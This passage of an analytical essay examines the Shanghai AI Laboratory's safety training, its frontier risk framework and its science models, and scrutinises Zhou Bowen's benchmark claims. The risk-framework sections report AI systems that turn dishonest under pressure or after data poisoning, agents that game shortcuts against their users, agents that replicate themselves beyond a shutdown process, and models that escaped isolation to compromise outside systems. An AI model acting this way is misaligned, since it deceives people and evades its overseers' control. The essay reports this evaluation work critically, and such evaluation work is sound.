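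The diagonal in the plot also covers only the further training, which came after Alibaba had given the model its knowledge and most of its general ability. The most informative comparison would be with a model that had the same reasoning training but no safety training. If that model did better on OlympiadBench, the safety training would have reduced capability. The laboratory reports no such comparison, so its results show that one model can improve in both safety and capability, but not whether the two helped each other.

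SafeLadder also worked on three other models, which answers the objection that this is a single case. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, SIUO rose from 30.8 to 84.2 and MMMU from 49.6 to 55.9. With the laboratory's InternVL3-78B, SIUO rose from 44.2 to 86.3, while MMMU and MathVista scores barely changed. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason, harmful responses on the StrongReject test fell from 62.0% to 0.2%. That model's score on competition mathematics rose by 7.1 points, but it lost about a point on GPQA Diamond and on an easier mathematics test. These results make a fluke unlikely, but they are less varied than they seem. InternVL3-78B contains a Qwen language model, and all three models had finished their main training before SafeLadder began.

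### Making AI safe or making safe AI

In September 2025, the position paper on R²AI ("resistant and resilient AI") set out a theory for the laboratory's wider programme. Sun and colleagues distinguish "Make AI Safe", which means adding alignment, red-teaming and guardrails to a system after building it, from "Make Safe AI", designing the system to be safe from the start. They consider the first approach brittle against unknown risks, and they doubt that existing designs for the second, such as mathematical guarantees, can cope with an open-ended world.

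By this distinction, SafeWork-R1 is mostly the kind of model that Sun and colleagues criticise, because it adds alignment training to another company's finished model. The laboratory would reply that the training makes safety part of the model's own reasoning. That distinguishes the training from a filter, but less clearly from ordinary alignment, which also changes the model.

Sun and colleagues propose an alternative, "safe-by-coevolution", modelled on the immune system. A fast model responds in real time, and a slow one checks and reasons. A "safety wind tunnel" subjects them to simulated attacks, and an external environment supplies realistic situations. The fast model gradually absorbs what the slow one has learned. The plan resembles the two-system design Zhou had proposed for specialised generalists, but it aims for safety rather than expertise.

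The argument for lasting safety is a proof by induction. If a system starts verifiably within a safety margin and each upgrade keeps it there, it stays safe. The conclusion follows only if every step is certain. If each upgrade had a 99% chance of preserving safety, independently of the others, the chance of staying safe through 100 upgrades would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sun and colleagues expect some failures and add a "reset-and-recover" procedure that halts an unsafe system and returns it to a verified checkpoint. This works if people notice the failure in time and can still stop the system. They acknowledge that a single catastrophic failure could be irreversible.

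They also disagree with researchers who would keep AI as a tool without goals of its own. They argue that systems should form their own goals under continual safety supervision, because stable goals would help safe behaviour carry over to new situations. This is a considerable gamble, since they also agree that intelligence, the power to act and self-generated goals are most dangerous in combination.

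### The risk framework and the zones of July 2025

As well as trying to build safer models, the laboratory tests other developers' models. Xinhua Silk Road reported in August 2025 that its platform had tested nearly a hundred. The laboratory also wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which covers the most severe risks, with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Version 1.0, published in July 2025, analyses a risk by looking at the environment in which a model runs, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, a model's ability to persuade is more dangerous in a propagandist's network of fake accounts than on a company's help desk.

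The framework turns the red and yellow lines of the 2024 position paper into three zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use with monitoring, while those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, its development or deployment should stop until the risk comes down. The laboratory applied the scheme to 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

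| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow for most models |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Green |
| Self-replication | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models |
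| Collusion between agents | No zone |

Chen and colleagues found that no model crossed a red line, but that newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. This is better evidence for Zhou's worry than any measured angle, because if capability rises while safety falls, the models are moving away from the 45° line regardless of the units used.

A model could behave badly and still be in the green zone. In the honesty test, about 83% of the models, when put under pressure, contradicted what they had said under neutral conditions, yet most were in the green zone for deception. A model's zone depended as much on where the laboratory set the yellow line as on how the model behaved.

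### Version 1.5 and its proposed remedies

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. It added 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its summary table no longer gives zones, so it is hard to tell whether any model had moved closer to a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues judged the risk from autonomous cyberattacks to be low at that stage.

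In persuasion tests, ten new models tried to change another model's opinion and succeeded in 82% to 99% of attempts. Liu and colleagues then used 9,566 records of human behaviour to train two Qwen models to hold their position. They report that the average shift in opinion fell by 62% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger. However, the printed starting average for the smaller model is too high, and its individual scores imply a fall of about 60%. The training makes a model harder to persuade, which is useful when AI agents negotiate with each other, but it does not protect people from a persuasive model.

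The deception experiment has the widest implications. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on clean data mixed with flawed medical answers. With only 1% of the data flawed, dishonesty on an unrelated test rose by about 30 percentage points in one model and 24 in another. In a related experiment, subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones. Data cleaning reduced the effect but did not remove it. The change log reads "Data cleaning is effective", but the main text describes it as insufficient. The finding matters for Zhou's specialist-generalist route because a few errors in a medical dataset could make a model less honest on unrelated subjects.

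Liu and colleagues also studied agents that store memories and build their own tools. These agents picked up shortcuts that earned high scores but worked against the interests of the people they served, and safety reminders in the prompt only partly helped. Results were more encouraging for agents that rewrote their own configuration files after reading Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Four models given one of these rewritten files followed fewer planted instructions, but for two of them the improvement was only 3.3 percentage points. Much of what the agents had read was about security, so other reading might have had a different effect.

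The new self-replication test used older models from 2025. Each agent had instructions to keep a service running while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies. To pass the final milestone, it had to start a separate deployment of itself outside that process's reach. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%, while 14 of the 21 model variants never did. The result is hard to interpret because the dangerous behaviour was also the correct solution to the task. The copies lacked the explicit approval that the first red line requires, but the agents were following an order, so the test is better evidence of their ability to replicate than of any tendency to do so unprompted.

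### What came later

Liu and colleagues concluded in February that current risks were manageable. During internal cybersecurity tests later that year, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The green zones of 2025 therefore describe older models and can't be used to judge the risks of current ones.

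The framework is now at version 2.0, which keeps the red and yellow lines. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adapted it to models that anyone can download and that their developers can no longer monitor or withdraw. That month, Concordia AI also carried out an evaluation for DeepSeek, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), under terms that gave DeepSeek no power to revise or veto the findings.

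### Layers of the ladder and use of the 45° line

In the 2025 version of the causal ladder, SafeLadder's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both belong to the lowest layer, approximate alignment. Two additions to SafeWork-R1 fit the intervenable layer better. The first uses scoring models to select among four possible continuations as the model writes its answer, which raised the safety score on an in-house test from 77.1 to 93.8. The second lets users edit the model's written reasoning directly. When the same question came up again, the model answered correctly over 90% of the time with the corrected reasoning, compared with about 60% when it received the whole earlier conversation.

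The claim to the reflectable layer is weaker. The laboratory describes "safety aha moments", when the model's internal state suddenly carries more information about a safe reference answer, often at words such as "remember" or "avoid". This is a correlation, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. To show that these moments make answers safer, researchers would have to suppress them and see whether the answers became less safe. Sun and colleagues' two highest levels, at which safety mechanisms evolve by themselves or come with mathematical proof, remain proposals for AI models. However, Xinhua Silk Road credits the laboratory with applying formal verification to software.

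SafeWork-R1 and R²AI include the 45° line in their plots, but it is not used to sort models into risk zones. Both risk reports cite the law as guidance, while the 2025 zones are defined only by the red and yellow lines. Chen and colleagues calculate a capability score by rescaling each benchmark result s to (s − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest results among the models tested. A model with 60 points in a field ranging from 20 to 80 gets 0.67. If a new model then scores 100, the first model's score drops to 0.5, so this score could not give a model a fixed distance from the 45° line. Neither report lists any of the laboratory's own models among those tested, so SafeWork-R1 has no risk zone.

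## The turn to scientific discovery, 2025 to 2026

Alongside its safety work, the laboratory applied the specialist-generalist route to the natural sciences with its main models. Science suits the route because it consists of many narrow fields, each with its own notation and comparatively little training text. *Intern-S1* (2025), the technical report on the first of these models, compared leading open models on popular benchmarks and on tests of chemistry and materials science. Newer models did much better on the popular benchmarks but no better on the scientific tests.

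### SAGE and its three layers

The laboratory calls its specialist-generalist design SAGE (Synergistic Architecture for Generalizable Experts). *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the report on the second model, lists SAGE's layers as Foundation, Fusion and Evolution. These roughly match the three layers of Zhou's 2024 plan, though the names no longer refer to fast and slow thinking.

Foundation is the base model, including the way it takes in data. *Towards AI4S 2.0*, the laboratory's announcement of Intern-S1-Pro, lists two changes under Foundation. One is a method of encoding position as a mixture of frequencies, which should help the model with wave-like signals as well as text. The other is a rebuilt encoder for measurements over time, such as heartbeats. It cuts a signal into segments whose length depends on the sampling rate, so the model can handle anything from one reading to a million.

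Judging by the two models, fusion means training general and scientific abilities together. Evolution refers to the hope that a model will keep improving through exploration and feedback. This layer is the least developed, because the downloadable Intern-S1-Pro has fixed parameters and does not learn from use. At the release, Zhou listed continuous learning and active exploration among the key challenges for such models.

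### Intern-S1: expertise without a loss of generality

Intern-S1 is a "mixture of experts" model with 241 billion parameters, of which it uses only 28 billion to process each word fragment. The laboratory started from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and its own image encoder, then trained the model on a further 5 trillion word fragments, over half of them scientific. It also changed how the model reads formulas, so that Intern-S1 represents the letter C differently when it stands for carbon in a molecule, cytosine in DNA or an option in a multiple-choice question.

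Reinforcement learning then covered more than 1,000 kinds of task at once. Rules and verifiers scored the answers a program could check. For open conversation, another model scored how close an answer came to the expected kind of response. A method called Mixture-of-Rewards turned these scores into a single number for training.

The table compares the result with Qwen3 and with the best score among three leading closed models of the time: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok-4.

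| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen3-235B | Intern-S1 | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 82.2 | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 71.1 | 77.3 | 87.5 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 81.5 | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 85.0 | 86.7 | 92.8 |
| SmolInstruct | Small molecules | 28.7 | 51.0 | 47.3 |
| ChemBench | Chemistry | 75.8 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
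| MatBench | Properties of materials | 52.1 | 75.0 | 67.9 |
| ProteinLMBench | Proteins | 59.8 | 63.1 | 67.7 |

Intern-S1 improved on all eight tests, which makes it better evidence for Zhou's route than UltraMedical, whose larger version gained in medicine but lost general ability. But the scores don't show that training on science improved Intern-S1's general ability, because the further training also included plenty of mathematics, logic and instruction-following.

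### Intern-S1-Pro against generalists and a specialist

The laboratory built Intern-S1-Pro by expanding Intern-S1 to a trillion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time, and training it on another 6 trillion word fragments. According to the laboratory's report, simply mixing scientific and general data can make a model worse at both. The team therefore rewrote database entries as ordinary sentences, varied the instructions and added worked reasoning. It also put different standing instructions before scientific and general examples so that the model would treat them as separate contexts. This separation is odd in a design based on fusion, and it works around the problem that the 2024 paper aimed to solve with a "data mixture law".

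| Benchmark | What it tests | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner | Reasoning in ten disciplines | 55.5 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Biology-Instruction | DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| SmolInstruct | Small molecules | 74.8 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| MatBench | Properties of materials | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| SFE | Scientific images and data | 52.7 | 47.5 | 58.9 |
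| MicroVQA | Microscopy | 63.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 86.6 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93.1 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 74.3 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

Intern-S1-Pro beat both closed models on six of the nine scientific benchmarks in the report, and Gemini 3 Pro led on the other three. One of Intern-S1-Pro's widest leads, on Biology-Instruction, may come partly from familiarity with the type of question, because the model had trained on the dataset that accompanies that benchmark. On MatBench, it scored 2.2 points lower than its much smaller predecessor, although the two models' reports used different settings.

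Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 over 21 tasks, compared with 39.24 for a specialist model, also called Biology-Instruction, trained on the same biological data. The laboratory concludes that general ability helps a model get more out of specialised data, a claim for which UltraMedical had offered almost no evidence.

Two tasks account for nearly half of the lead. Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 on protein fluorescence, against 2.57 for the specialist, and it led by 53 points on classifying enzymes. Without these two tasks, the specialist averages about 42 and Intern-S1-Pro about 50. Intern-S1-Pro still wins on 15 of the remaining 19 tasks, so the lead is real, but its cause is unclear. Intern-S1-Pro was larger, had broader training and received a more fluently worded version of the data. To separate these effects, the team would need to train a model of the same size on biology alone.

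### No safety scores for the main models

Neither the Intern-S1 report nor the Intern-S1-Pro report contains a safety evaluation. For Intern-S1, the laboratory used safety as one criterion for choosing training answers and included a "safety" category in its data, but none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether the model is safe. The laboratory may have run safety tests without publishing them.

Intern-S1-Pro can be placed on the capability axis of Zhou's graph but not on the safety axis, which is the clearest sign that the specialist-generalist route and the AI-45° law have developed separately. The missing safety measurement matters more than it would for an ordinary chatbot, because the model works with proteins and chemical synthesis and anyone can download it. The laboratory had already shown with SafeWork-R1 that it could measure safety and capability together.

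### Research as "the next coding"

During 2026, Zhou presented science more as the way to improve AI than as a use for it. In March, he told the China Development Forum in Beijing that scientific discovery was the ultimate test of intelligence, according to GMT8 Press' *Zhou Bowen* (2026). At WAIC in July, he added the slogan "Research is the next Coding".

Zhou gave his reasoning in the published text of his WAIC speech. He said that AI's success rate at coding had risen from under 5% to over 88% in about a year and a half, though he named no benchmark. He credited fast feedback, because a program runs or fails within seconds and the model learns from the result. An experiment may take months, and even then the feedback can mislead. In *“AGI4S六问”之再思考* (2026), a speech from September, he gave the example of a paper that one conference rejects and the next names its best paper.

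Zhou saw three obstacles. Models observe the world passively, so they learn correlations instead of causes. Harder problems provide less feedback. And scientists publish their successes, so models have few failures to learn from. The first obstacle draws on Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening, which Zhou had used in 2024 to classify safety techniques and was applying to capability by 2026.

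Zhou's larger ambition is for AI to change how scientists think. He told Huang (2026), in *WAIC大咖说*, that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, was still a "tool revolution". He attributed its success to a clear objective and plenty of data, which few scientific problems have. He imagined an AI in 1905 that knew special relativity and Riemann's geometry and derived general relativity by itself.

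He calls the programme AGI for Science (AGI4S), though he said in September that it does not depend on AI reaching AGI. The laboratory also redefined the abbreviation SGI, which had stood for Specialized Generalist Intelligence, the milestone that Zhang and colleagues had proposed. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) uses it for "Scientific General Intelligence", the ability to carry out the whole cycle of research. A model could reach the earlier milestone by excelling in one field, but that would not be enough to reach the new one.

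### The Duanyan platform

Zhou launched the Duanyan (书生·端砚) platform in the same July speech. The name combines the laboratory's "scholar" brand with a prized type of inkstone. The platform is meant to supply the feedback that science lacks. It plans a study, runs simulations, sends experiments to laboratory equipment in different places and returns the results to the model. China National Radio's *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲* (2026) describes a "Mobius" architecture that stores knowledge separately from reasoning, so the system can draw on shared facts and call up specialised reasoning as needed. This design resembles the separate modules that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024.

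The platform also records failed attempts, corrections and expert judgements for further training. If this works, it would be the first real content for SAGE's Evolution layer.

Two early results come from the laboratory's partners. A group at Tsinghua University used Duanyan to improve a protein and, after two rounds, found a variant that performed 77% better than the best one previously reported in *Nature*. The key mutations lay outside the region that biologists had considered functional. At Wuhan University, researchers faced nearly two million possible combinations of conditions in an electrochemical process. Zhou said the platform had cut development time from 5–10 years to one or two. Duanyan was two months old at the time, so this figure must be partly a projection or include work on an earlier version. Neither account compares these results with what the same scientists could achieve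 using other AI tools.

Duanyan's three "trust and security" features are a complete record of each study, cross-checking by several AI agents, and local computing to protect data. They make research easier to verify and keep confidential. They do not address dangerous requests from users, which are a more direct concern for a platform that can order physical experiments than for a chatbot.

### Tracing the figures of July 2026

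Zhou supported his claim that AI is weak at science with three figures. The most striking was that the best models completed only 3% of tasks on an end-to-end research benchmark from the Allen Institute, a rate that had not changed in 18 months. His description fits E2E-Bench, part of the institute's AstaBench suite. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), a paper on the harder version of that test, explains that completion rates are so low because an agent has to design, program, run, analyse and report a study, and moderate failure rates at each step compound.

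If a project has ten independent steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 60% of the time finishes 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of projects. At 70% it finishes 2.8%, and at 90%, 35%. The completion rate can therefore stay near zero while the agent improves substantially, then rise quickly. Zhou said that most models scored between 60% and 70% in research work, which fits this pattern. His 3% figure shows that AI was unreliable over a whole project, but it is poor evidence that progress had stopped.

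Other tests give higher rates. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 review, cites one in which the best systems finished 20 of 97 complete scientific workflows. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of 93 papers from various disciplines, and its average score for partial progress was 59%. These results show how much the figure depends on the test. They don't show an improvement on 3%, because reproducing a paper is easier than making a discovery.

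Zhou also said that leading models scored no more than 50 points on a benchmark that the laboratory had built with 100 scientists from ten fields. This is probably *ResearchClawBench* (2026), which has 40 tasks in ten fields. The best agent tested on it averaged 21.5. Zhou called the scores far below a pass, but a score of 50 on *ResearchClawBench* means that the agent has matched the quality of the published paper behind the task without seeing that paper.

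The third figure, 17.8%, comes from *NatureBench* (2026), a set of 90 computational tasks from *Nature*-family journals. The paper lists Zhou as a co-author, and his former start-up Frontis.AI produced the benchmark with Tsinghua. An agent gets the data and the question but not the original paper's method, and has four hours to match the published result. The benchmark measures the relative gap g = (m − s)/|s|, where m is the agent's score and s is the published one, with the sign reversed if lower scores are better. An agent "surpasses" the original paper if g is above 0.1.

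Claude Opus 4.7 surpassed the paper on 17.8% of tasks. It at least matched the paper on 47.8%, a figure missing from the published text of Zhou's speech. The threshold for surpassing a paper is also very strict for some tasks. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.95, even a perfect score gives g = 0.05/0.95, about 0.053, so no agent can reach the threshold. The benchmark's analysis of how agents succeeded supports Zhou better than the headline figure does. Successful agents mostly turned scientific questions into familiar prediction problems and seldom invented a method.

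Huang's interview contains a stronger claim, that the best model could not reproduce even one *Nature*-level paper when given all the references and data. NatureBench contradicts this. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the core result in 30 of the 90 tasks when the team supplied the source paper.

### Did general models gain expertise slowly?

Zhou's own speeches now contain evidence against the premise of his 2024 case, that general models become expert only slowly. By his account, general models went from failure to near-mastery in coding in a year and a half. In September, he also said that 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours to produce a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports that Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5.1 completed 67.1% of 85 hard programming tasks in scientific software, given an hour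 for each.

The simplest reading is that the premise was wrong. Developers kept improving general models, and expertise followed.

Zhou's supporters can reply that these models became expert partly because their developers gave them intensive training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, as well as general training. On this reading, the leading companies adopted specialist-generalist integration without using the name, and their success supports Zhou's approach. The low scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on biological sequences fit this explanation, since models have been less expert in areas where they get little targeted training.

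This reply weakens the case for Zhou's route. If any general model with extra training in mathematics counts as integration, the route is hardly an alternative to what OpenAI and Google were already doing. The reply also fits any outcome, because fast progress in a field would show that developers had specialised and slow progress would show that they had not.

The laboratory's two reports offer a better test, since they cover six of the same scientific benchmarks seven months apart. Google's leading model improved on all six and overtook Intern-S1 on four. Its score rose from 40.4 to 58.3 on SmolInstruct and from 43.0 to 58.9 on SFE. OpenAI's leading model improved on five but lost eight points on MatBench. Differences in settings make the exact changes uncertain, and Google may have added scientific training data. Even so, general models clearly improved in science. The premise now looks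 false as a general rule, though it may still hold in fields with little data and slow feedback, which Zhou has since made the focus of his argument.

### From a 45° line to a mountain path

At WAIC 2026, Zhou also used a new comparison to explain the AI-45° law. He told Fan and Jiang (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, that people used to see development and safety as a tug of war, but that he preferred to think of climbing a mountain, where each step up needs secure footing. A climber shouldn't ignore danger to reach the summit, or stand still for the sake of safety.

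The image is close to China's official phrase "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase covers national security as well as the behaviour of AI models. Zhou praised China's leaders for following this approach consistently, and contrasted their consistency with the changing policies of the United States and the disagreements within Europe. Because his principle matches official policy so closely, it is of little use for judging that policy, since almost any mixture of promotion and regulation can count as coordination.

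The climbing metaphor adds no measurement, threshold or deadline. Taken literally, though, it is stricter than the original law, which allowed safety to fall behind for a while, because a climber needs a foothold at every step. A developer could turn this into a rule that anyone can check by publishing a safety evaluation with each new model and not releasing any model that fails it. The Intern-S1-Pro report would not meet this standard.

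Zhou also divided the risks of AI into two kinds. As a tool, AI can attack computer networks or repair their weaknesses, depending on who uses it. As a "cognitive subject", it may develop in ways that people can't foresee, like a charming tiger cub that may later turn on its owners. The distinction is useful because the two risks need different tests. An evaluator can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but an AI's good behaviour at an early stage is weak evidence of how it will behave later. The laboratory's risk framework already covers both kinds, so the new wording adds no tests.
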